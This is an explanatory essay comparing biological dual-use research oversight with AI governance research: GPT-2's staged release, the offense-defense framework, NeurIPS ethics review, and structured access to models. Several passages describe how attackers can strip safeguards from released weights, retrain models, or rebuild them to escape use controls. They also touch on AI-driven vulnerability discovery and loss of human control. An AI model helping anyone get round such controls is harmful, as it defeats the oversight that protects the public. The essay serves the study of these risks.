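# Dual-use research oversight as a model for AI: the work of GovAI scholars

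## How dual-use research is reviewed in biology, and why AI scholars looked at it

Dual-use research is scientific work with a legitimate purpose that could also help someone do harm. Much of microbiology is dual-use to some degree, because growing and altering a pathogen takes largely the same techniques whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. Governments therefore review only a much narrower class. American officials call it dual-use research of concern (DURC), which they define as life-science research whose results someone could foreseeably and directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The definition dates from a 2012 federal policy and appears in *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness office. The word "directly" narrows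 the class a good deal, since it excludes basic findings that would need years of further work before they could hurt anyone.

Like biologists, AI researchers publish work that others can misuse, so some AI policy scholars have looked to biology. Much of the early thinking came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded at Oxford in 2018. It became an independent non-profit in 2021. Dafoe worked on the problem with Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral student in Oxford's law faculty. Markus Anderljung, who has led policy research at GovAI, and Julian Hazell, then a researcher there, worked on it a few years later.

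### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

For decades, American policy treated scientific results as roughly either open or classified. A directive that President Reagan issued in 1985 kept fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and required the government to use classification when it had to control results. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), an expert committee had identified a small "gray area" between open and secret work in 1982, but the Reagan administration did not try to regulate it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control over who could hold dangerous pathogens but did not restrict the publication of results.

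In 2005 the U.S. government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts, to advise federal agencies on dual-use research. The board could make recommendations, but it had no power to stop an experiment or block the publication of a paper.

Its hardest case came in 2011. The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) studied whether it could start spreading between people, using ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air between animals in separate cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison joined a mutated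 H5N1 surface protein to genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and the hybrid also spread between ferrets in respiratory droplets. The results suggested that H5N1 might be only a handful of mutations away from causing a human pandemic. This was useful for monitoring wild birds for those mutations, but it could also help someone make the virus.

In December 2011 the board advised the two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the work. But flu surveillance teams and vaccine researchers still needed those details, and nobody had a practical, lawful way to give them only to those people. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay, partly for that reason.

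The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, including Fouchier's clarification that ferrets infected through the air had not died. It changed its advice and voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he had obtained an export licence from the Dutch government. In April the US government rewrote the board's charter and, as the National Academies note, removed its remit to review specific experiments.

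Whether or not the papers should have been published in full, it is hard to call this a success for review at the point of publication. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta, so the only decision left was how much of the text to print. The board changed its advice partly because it had better evidence, but the lack of any channel for restricted sharing also pushed everyone towards publishing everything or nothing.

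### Moving the review to the start of a project

The first federal DURC policy came out in the same days of March 2012 as the board's second vote. It covered agencies that fund or conduct research, and a companion policy of 2014 covered the institutions that receive the money. Together they put the main check long before a manuscript existed. A project went through it like this:

1. The lead researcher checked whether the work involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu.
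2. If it did, a review body at the institution considered whether the work would produce any of seven effects: making the agent more harmful, defeating immunity or a vaccine, conferring resistance to treatment or helping the agent escape detection, making it more stable or transmissible, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a host population more susceptible, or recreating an extinct agent.
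3. A match on both counts did not settle the matter. The review body then decided whether the project met the definition of DURC.
4. If so, the institution told the funding agency within 30 days, weighed the risks against the benefits, and sent the agency a draft plan for reducing the risk within 90. The plan could change the experiments, tighten security or settle in advance how the team would communicate its results.
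5. The agency approved the plan, and the review body went over it again every year.

The government enforced both policies through federal funding. An institution that ignored the rules could lose its funding, and a private laboratory that took no federal funds had no obligations under either policy. According to the National Academies, the government aimed to oversee the research and did not intend to prohibit it or its publication. Officials left the first judgement to institutions because, in ASPR's view, institutions know their own laboratories best.

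A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but research can easily fall outside it. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a broader policy with two categories. The first, DURC, now covered many more agents and nine experimental outcomes instead of seven. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), which are pathogens that experimenters have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to escape existing immunity, so that they may threaten public health. Proposals to create or work with PEPPs needed a further review at the federal department level. COGR, an association of research universities, called the expansion vast and warned of substantial new burdens on researchers and review bodies. For computational work the policy was only advisory. It encouraged institutions to monitor models that could directly enable someone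 to design a PEPP or a novel agent.

The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also covered "dangerous gain-of-function" research, roughly, experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. NIH (2025) applied the order to its own grants that June. It would end support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such work at least until a new policy was in place.

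OSTP missed its deadline by more than ten months. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026 and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its seven forbidden outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. It drops the list of agents, however, so work on any biological agent can qualify if the consequences for society could be serious enough. A project that meets the definition now gets no federal money, whereas under the old rules it got a plan.

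Work that only might produce one of the seven outcomes, which the policy calls "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still go ahead, but a single national review body must first recommend it to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers still write a risk-mitigation plan, but it now has to show how they will avoid doing dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than how they will do DURC safely. If a project becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The national body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

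Oversight is much lighter at publication, the stage where the H5N1 dispute took place. The U.S. government suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review for manuscripts on potential gain-of-function work, but leaves the decision to them.

Microbiologists have objected to the breadth of the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that shutting down these categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The policy also seems less clear than officials suggest. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes it as a "single, clear standard", but whether a project counts depends on what experts expect to happen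 with "non-trivial likelihood" and, under a footnote, on how they weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible damage. Two competent panels applying those terms could easily disagree about the H5N1 experiments.

As of December 2026, the policy exists but the system for carrying it out is still being set up. Agencies had until 18 October to create the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. In a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH continued all its existing research pauses until it could issue its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described that research as paused and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance.

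### From virology to AI

The argument over the ferret experiments continued after 2012. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function work in October 2014, asked the NSABB for advice, and lifted the pause in December 2017. Two months later Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors, including Dafoe, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of how criminals, terrorists and states might exploit AI. They proposed that AI researchers explore assessing risks before publication in technical areas of special concern, and use the assessment to help decide how much to share. They also cited the gain-of-function debate as a model of healthy discussion, since biologists had argued publicly and at length about whether some results were too dangerous to produce or publish, a debate AI researchers had barely started.

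AI had few existing procedures for reviewing the risks of research. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 to describe how the field normally shared its work. Reviewers at the main conferences judged papers on scientific merit. Authors then uploaded their code to public sites, often with the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Risk to society had no set role in this process, and Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to give it one. AI systems left the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", in his phrase, because colleagues received them as scientific findings and judged them by scientific standards.

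The immunity matters more in AI than it would in most sciences. AI researchers build the thing they study, and Shevlane points out that others can take it, adapt it and use it. Someone who wanted to misuse Fouchier's paper would still have needed a laboratory, virus samples and considerable skill, whereas someone who downloads a model already has a working system, though a large one needs expensive computers to run.

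Shevlane compares AI with nuclear physics, computer security and virology, three fields whose researchers had already faced the question of what to publish. States took part in publication decisions in all three fields, but not in AI at the time. Physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission quiet by voluntary agreement before wartime governments took over, and since 1954 American law has let the government classify information about nuclear weapons even when it does not own that information. In the early 1980s, some American cryptographers began sending papers to the National Security Agency for voluntary review before publication. In virology, the NSABB could only advise, but both journals waited for its advice.

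Shevlane's other difference is that people in AI disagreed even about the nature of the risk. Fouchier's critics and defenders were all concerned with a pandemic, though they disagreed about how likely one was and whether the knowledge was worth it. Shevlane lists a much looser set of worries about AI, including autonomous weapons, surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions, lost jobs and the loss of human control over very capable systems. In a 2022 survey he cites, a minority of researchers (36%) agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war. A review body modelled on biology's would first have to decide what to look for, because AI has no obvious counterpart to the list of 15 agents and seven effects.

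Governments have come closer since he wrote, mostly by overseeing finished models rather than papers. Britain set up a public institute in 2023 that tests leading models, some of them before release, by agreement with the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn. In January 2025 the US government adopted export controls on the weights of some advanced models, exempting any that developers had already published, but it abandoned the rule that May. None of these measures created a body like the NSABB to review AI papers.

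The American government has so far chosen to monitor the use of AI in biology. Its July 2026 prohibition doesn't cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the one new measure aimed at AI, an interagency group that OSTP will convene to monitor developments. The firmer controls apply to physical materials, and officials have more practice checking laboratory orders than computer models. A month before the policy came out, according to Nextgov, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter that called on lawmakers to require screening of online orders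 for synthetic DNA. In November NIH told its grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, starting in July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School.

GovAI's three central papers predate most of these measures. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote about whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, Shevlane (2022) about letting people use a model without handing it over, and Anderljung and Hazell (2023) about when limits on capabilities are justified. None of the three examines DURC policy by name. Where the papers make no comparison with biology, readers have to draw one from the arguments.

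## Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders?

A dispute over a language model led Shevlane and Dafoe to ask, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any passage of text fluently for a page or more. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

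The phrase comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes the program, gives it time to write a fix, and then publishes the flaw. OpenAI had no such company to tell, so it adopted staged release, publishing successively larger versions of its model and watching for misuse in between. A version about a quarter of the full size came out in May, one about half the full size in August, and the whole model in November.

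OpenAI had named both biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long experience of such decisions, but its critics argued mostly from cybersecurity. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues in Seattle built Grover, a similar model trained to write fake news. They published the code and the smaller versions, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Zellers argued in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that these models were still too clumsy to do much damage. A serious adversary could train a bigger one anyway, he argued, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. He added that defenders had to study real attack tools, as security researchers do. Grover itself could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy.

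Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. In September his team released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. By then he accepted that there was a danger, but saw it as a reason to publish. In Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, he compared the release to information security research, where people need access to dangerous tools to guard against them.

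Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already gone further in August by publishing their own copy of the full-size GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, neither student had worked on language models before, and one training run took about $50,000 of computing. Replication was a little harder than this suggests. Shevlane learned from his interviews that Google, wanting to show off its chips, had given the pair about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of which went on failed or redundant attempts.

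Shevlane calls staged release a partial success. Attackers had to wait roughly four to seven months to download a comparable model, and several companies held back their own models until OpenAI released its own. One of them, AI21, did so even though it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk.

### What the framework weighs

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether sharing a piece of knowledge increases or reduces harm from deliberate misuse. They call the net effect the security value of disclosure. It depends on the knowledge's offense-defense balance, which is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. Scholars of international relations had long applied this idea to weapons such as the machine gun.

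How much publication helps attackers depends largely on counterfactual possession, the chance that they would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. The more likely they are to discover it themselves or learn it from one another, the less harm publication adds. Researchers often also argue that some other group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument because they want a researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

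The events of 2019 show why. The Brown students built their copy of GPT-2 by adapting Grover's code. Zellers's team released the largest Grover in September, noting that other large models were already public. An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release of GPT-2 in November. Each group could plausibly say that its own release changed little, and each release strengthened that excuse for the next group.

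Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, did apply something like the field-wide rule. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to release it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, told him that this model would probably do little harm, but that AI needed a norm of letting cautious labs take their time. Leahy withheld the model, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

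Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment or further expertise. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, because they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

Publication therefore matters most to people who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone." Who falls in it depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had not thought of it, code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help people who cannot afford the training. By this reasoning, OpenAI's partial release mainly held back people with little money or skill. The Brown students did not need the weights once they had free computing.

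For defenders, the framework has five factors:

1. Defenders may already have the knowledge. Publication can also sound the alarm, which is valuable when a system has many hidden flaws, but redundant when everyone can see the one obvious way to misuse it.
2. Like attackers, defenders have to be able to understand the work and put it to use.
3. Disclosure may bring more people and organisations into the search for a solution.
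4. An effective solution may or may not exist. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are built into the system, and some attacks would overwhelm any defence.
5. Someone has to spread the solution. A company can change its own website centrally, but it takes far longer to get millions of people to replace hardware or change their habits.

These factors matter more when an attack could do more harm, whether publishing helps attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula for combining the factors and say that measuring and weighing them will need much more work. They want researchers to compare several forms of release, such as publishing results without code or publishing an attack together with a defence against it.

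### Software flaws, viruses, locks and uranium

Disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a given flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

There may be no defence against a new virus. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, for example. Publishing a method for making a pathogen could protect people mainly by helping scientists develop a vaccine or treatment, so it offers much less protection if they can't develop one. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the balance could shift towards publishing where scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

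In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key to all of them. The reliable fix was hard to spread because it meant giving up master keys, which are useful, and replacing locks by hand across the world. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal.

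Uranium enrichment is the clearest example of research that favours attackers. If scientists had published this research in the 1960s, it would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them protect their own. Shevlane and Dafoe note, however, that nuclear weapons can also deter attacks.

The 2026 discovery of a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is a useful test of whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders. Digital signatures are used to check that a message or website is genuine, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers and its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking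 a small version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

Publishing the attack on HAWK clearly favoured defence. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so there was nothing to break into, and one team could carry out the whole remedy. The factors on the attackers' side of the framework did weigh against publishing. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so attackers probably did not have it, and Anthropic released demonstration code. Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

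The decision to publish would have been much harder if banks and browsers had already depended on HAWK. Anthropic raises that possibility and says that academia, government and industry will have to help decide what researchers should do. There may also be too few people to check the findings. Claude took about a week to find a separate attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK case also does not support publishing the model. Anthropic disclosed one flaw in an unused scheme, but Mythos Preview can find flaws in a great deal of software that people use, and the company kept it from general release.

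### Why AI research may favour attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about AI starts from the defenders' need for a workable fix. Digital systems are usually the easiest to patch at scale, while physical and social systems are much harder. AI automates tasks that normally take human intelligence, so people who misuse it can often have it stand in for a person on the phone, by email or on social media, and so exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice. That habit is useful and hard to give up. Telling the public to distrust what it hears or reads may also lead people to stop believing things that are true.

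Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that software for detecting AI output will generally be enough to prevent misuse. Attackers can test their output against a detector and keep whatever gets through, and Zellers's team found that Grover articles filtered this way were harder to catch unless the detector had trained on many of them. A detector for faked voices might also have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 supports their doubts. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a usable text detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy, while its research was reaching the low to mid 90s. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine articles would raise 50,000 false alarms per million of them.

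The last premise concerns who already has the knowledge. The defenders are often large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably reach the same insight unaided. Some attackers could too, particularly states, but many have less talent and computing power, and Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging all attackers by the most capable. Their description of defenders seems too broad, since an employee who answers a call from a faked chief executive has no research team, though a technical paper would not protect that employee much either.

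They tentatively conclude from these premises that publication will, on balance, harm security in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and more often than in computer security. They call the analysis preliminary and expect variation within the field. GPT-2 did little visible damage. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know of every threat.

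Shevlane and Dafoe intend the framework as one input to a decision about publication. It leaves out the benefits of openness other than security, including scientific progress, economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. Even if publishing a result would clearly harm security on balance, that would not show that researchers should withhold it.

### Judging a line of research

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast AI with several fields, including biology, and warn against adopting any field's habits without checking that its assumptions hold for AI. They want researchers to consider the family of models and methods that a paper is likely to lead to, whereas DURC review judges one project at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe do not draw this comparison with DURC themselves.

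Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of GPT-2, which some critics thought useless for propaganda because nobody could control what it wrote about. Within months, Grover and CTRL let users steer the text with a headline or a topic. A reviewer who looked only at GPT-2 would have mistaken a temporary weakness for a safeguard. But reviewers can assess a particular experiment more reliably than they can forecast a research programme, and almost any basic AI method could eventually contribute to something harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that "AI" is too broad a category to judge as a whole, but leave open how far ahead a reviewer should look.

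Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, came closer to the DURC model. Drawing explicitly on biology and computer security, they suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, which might leave fewer results to restrict later. They also recognized that this is difficult because AI researchers often build general capabilities, whose eventual uses are hard to predict that early.

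Whittlestone and Ovadya were more worried than Shevlane and Dafoe about the harm that restricting research might do. If laboratories share less, a few rich companies and countries may come to control the technology, and a company can use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping a commercial advantage. They thought that established, legitimate procedures could reduce this danger substantially. OpenAI had no such procedure to follow in 2019, and Leahy at first thought its caution was corporate greed.

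### Should only the added risk count?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) raise a later objection, about the baseline, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the risk that matters is marginal risk, the harm that a model with public weights adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed the added risk.

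Much of this fits Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, since counterfactual possession also concerns what attackers could do anyway. But they reject the defence that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, because a long series of small steps can lead a field somewhere dangerous. It is not obvious how the added-risk test would stop such a series if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Without some such test, though, a laboratory could do real harm to science and competition by withholding a model while attackers used an equivalent one. The added-risk test seems better suited to judging a single release, while the question of where the whole field is heading seems better suited to setting a norm.

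### Recent evidence from cybersecurity

Since 2020, AI models have become good enough at finding software flaws for researchers to test whether they help attackers or defenders more. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives reasons to expect attackers to gain more. Attackers can fail repeatedly with little consequence, need only a few successes, and can remove the safeguards from models whose weights they hold. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contrary evidence from live contests between AI agents. Attackers had no statistically significant advantage in breaking in, even when defenders had to keep their services running, though each contest lasted only 15 minutes.

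Mosk (2026) provides better evidence in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview from spring 2026. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them, which suggests that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes, and Anthropic had not chosen the firms at random.

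This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view of software, where defenders can write and distribute fixes. It is little evidence about faked voices, and defenders may be worse off in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there. Glasswing also tested early access for selected defenders while the model stayed closed to the public, so its results are not evidence for publishing the weights. The arrangement had the kind of drawback that Whittlestone and Ovadya feared, because independent security researchers did not get the model, and neither did any company in China or Russia, however many people relied on its software.

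## From reviewing papers to controlling access to models

AI research has come closest to reviewing papers for harm at NeurIPS, one of the field's two leading conferences. After complaints on Twitter about several papers from 2019, including one on generating a face from a voice recording, the organisers of the 2020 conference recruited 22 ethics reviewers. They also asked authors for a short statement on how their work might affect society.

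Very few papers reached the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and accepted 1,899, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview*. Technical reviewers could flag any submission, but it went to ethics review only if they had also rated it highly. Thirteen papers met both conditions, according to the organisers' results quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a dataset or discussing risks more clearly. The blogger could not tell what criteria had led to the four rejections.

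In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers expanded the pool to 105 reviewers and sent them flagged papers regardless of quality, but rejected only one paper on ethical grounds. A NeurIPS retrospective called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". Flagging later became routine, and in 2023 NeurIPS counted 502 flagged papers, or 3.77% of submissions.

Shevlane interviewed one of the 2020 organisers and read the 2021 reviews of 14 papers. He concluded that the process mostly governed how researchers wrote about risk. One team had developed a way to identify people by how they play chess, which might also work on how they write. When the conference asked for more discussion of the ethics, the team added a section arguing that studying the technique in a harmless setting would help people understand its dangers. The conference accepted the paper with the method unchanged.

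He blames the conference publication system for much of this weakness. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, but AI affects society through techniques that accumulate over decades. The paper that introduced backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, came out in 1986, and nobody could have listed its consequences then. The organisers also do not require an impact statement for very general or theoretical work, an exemption that could cover much of what NeurIPS publishes.

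Authors also had good reason to write blandly, since they wanted their papers accepted. At another conference, one team wrote that human-level AI might escape human control. When a reviewer asked for something more specific to the paper, the team replaced the passage with a statement that they could foresee no negative impact.

Rejection was too harsh a penalty for conferences to use often. If the danger lies in making AI more capable, the most dangerous papers will often be the best ones, which a conference would struggle to reject. NeurIPS gave a best-paper award in 2020 to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, even though OpenAI was worried about how people would misuse the model. Once a paper is published, its authors cannot see who is using the results, let alone stop them.

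DURC review, which Shevlane does not compare with the conference, would have avoided some of these problems by starting before the research did. It would not have solved the first problem, because DURC reviewers also assess one project at a time.

Many AI researchers were open to review in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, led from GovAI, of 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. It was conducted in the autumn of 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Some 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the survey defined such review as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, which is well short of a veto, and only 17% of the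 researchers contacted took part. Asked what researchers must always share, 84% included a general description of their methods, but only 22% included the trained model.

### A model as information and as a tool

Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that the debate about publication was too narrow because it focused on which information to share and which to conceal, when a trained model is also a tool. Its weights are a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but with a suitable computer they can also use that file to generate an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building.

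Under what Shevlane calls structured access, the developer limits how users can interact with a system. These limits are meant to prevent users from causing harm with the system, intentionally or not, and from altering or rebuilding it to get around the restrictions.

He argues in part that withholding information works well for facts but badly for technology. A hospital can disclose some of a patient's records and keep the rest private. But a weapon design or a piece of software is "how-to" information, and the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. Anyone who knows enough to use the technology can use it for almost anything, so sharing only some of the information cannot allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

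Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it, including the offensive replies. Shevlane allows that people willing to go to that trouble may have been more responsible on average, but this is a very crude way to control what people do with a chatbot.

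Information is also impossible to take back. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, or becomes so when someone combines it with another technology, the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer also cannot be sure that the people it trusted with copies will not pass them on.

Much of this also applies to the dispute over the H5N1 papers, though Shevlane does not use that example here. The NSABB faced the problem of how to get the findings to vaccine researchers without releasing them to everyone, and structured access is an answer to that problem for software. A journal could not have offered structured access to the H5N1 methods, because a reader has to know a laboratory method to use it.

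### Controlling use and copying

Use controls, one of the two kinds of control that structured access needs, determine who can use a system, for what and how. A developer can build them into the software, for example by training the model so that it never learns a dangerous skill or by filtering its output. It can also build them into the procedure for getting access. To keep a language model from making medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical material from the training data, but it might be simpler to vet users and turn away anyone planning to use the model for diagnosis.

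Controls on modification and reproduction protect the controls on use. A user who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer prevented, and a user with the training code and data can build a new version without the restrictions. The developer therefore has to keep the weights, code and data private, guard its servers against theft and limit how many queries each user can send.

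Shevlane describes ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone alters them. He expects this to be "an uphill struggle" but sometimes necessary, for example in a self-driving car, which cannot depend on an internet connection. For most purposes he prefers to keep the model on the developer's servers. By this standard, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access, because OpenAI gave away each version outright.

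The original case is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online interface from June 2020. Approved users sent in text and received the model's continuation, and other companies could build products on GPT-3 with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and prohibited others, such as writing spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

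The interface let OpenAI make quite fine distinctions between uses. OpenAI did not want anyone to build a chatbot that would talk about anything, but would probably have accepted one that answered only questions about mathematics. The company building the mathematics chatbot could put a few examples in front of each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss politics, and GPT-3 would tend to follow the pattern. OpenAI could see these prompts and, in theory, notice if the chatbot began to discuss other subjects. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for keeping the model to itself, as Shevlane acknowledges.

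The main change is in when oversight happens. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for GovAI's blog, relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects on society, it is too late to undo them. A developer that keeps its model can watch what users do, then restrict what the model offers or withdraw it. Shevlane does not compare this with DURC oversight. Under the 2014 DURC policy, institutions reviewed their plans every year, so oversight continued after a project began. But their control effectively ended when the results were published, while a model's developer can keep changing the rules after release.

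### Screening DNA orders

Shevlane draws his own parallel with biology from the sale of synthetic DNA. Some laboratories print DNA sequences to order. Most customers want them for useful research, but someone could use them to make a bioweapon, so the laboratory has to screen each order. As printing machines spread, some people have called for manufacturers to build in locks that limit what the machines can make.

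Unlike a reviewer of research, the supplier can decide whether to make a particular sequence for a particular customer without judging whether the customer's whole project is wise. It can decide again when the next order arrives. An AI company that checks users and their requests is in much the same position.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the connection with DURC that Shevlane did not. They cite the H5N1 dispute as a precedent for restricting the spread of results, and argue that AI systems able to produce new knowledge quickly would make the problem harder. For sensitive research they suggest structured access, in which trusted institutions would use such systems through monitored interfaces, with identity checks and detailed records. They also warn that screening at established laboratories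 may not be enough if customers can use unsupervised desktop DNA printers. Models that anyone can download create the same difficulty for AI.

### Does this give developers too much power?

One objection to structured access is that it lets AI companies decide who may use a powerful technology. Because they sell the product, they may decide badly, and they may not have to explain their decisions to anyone.

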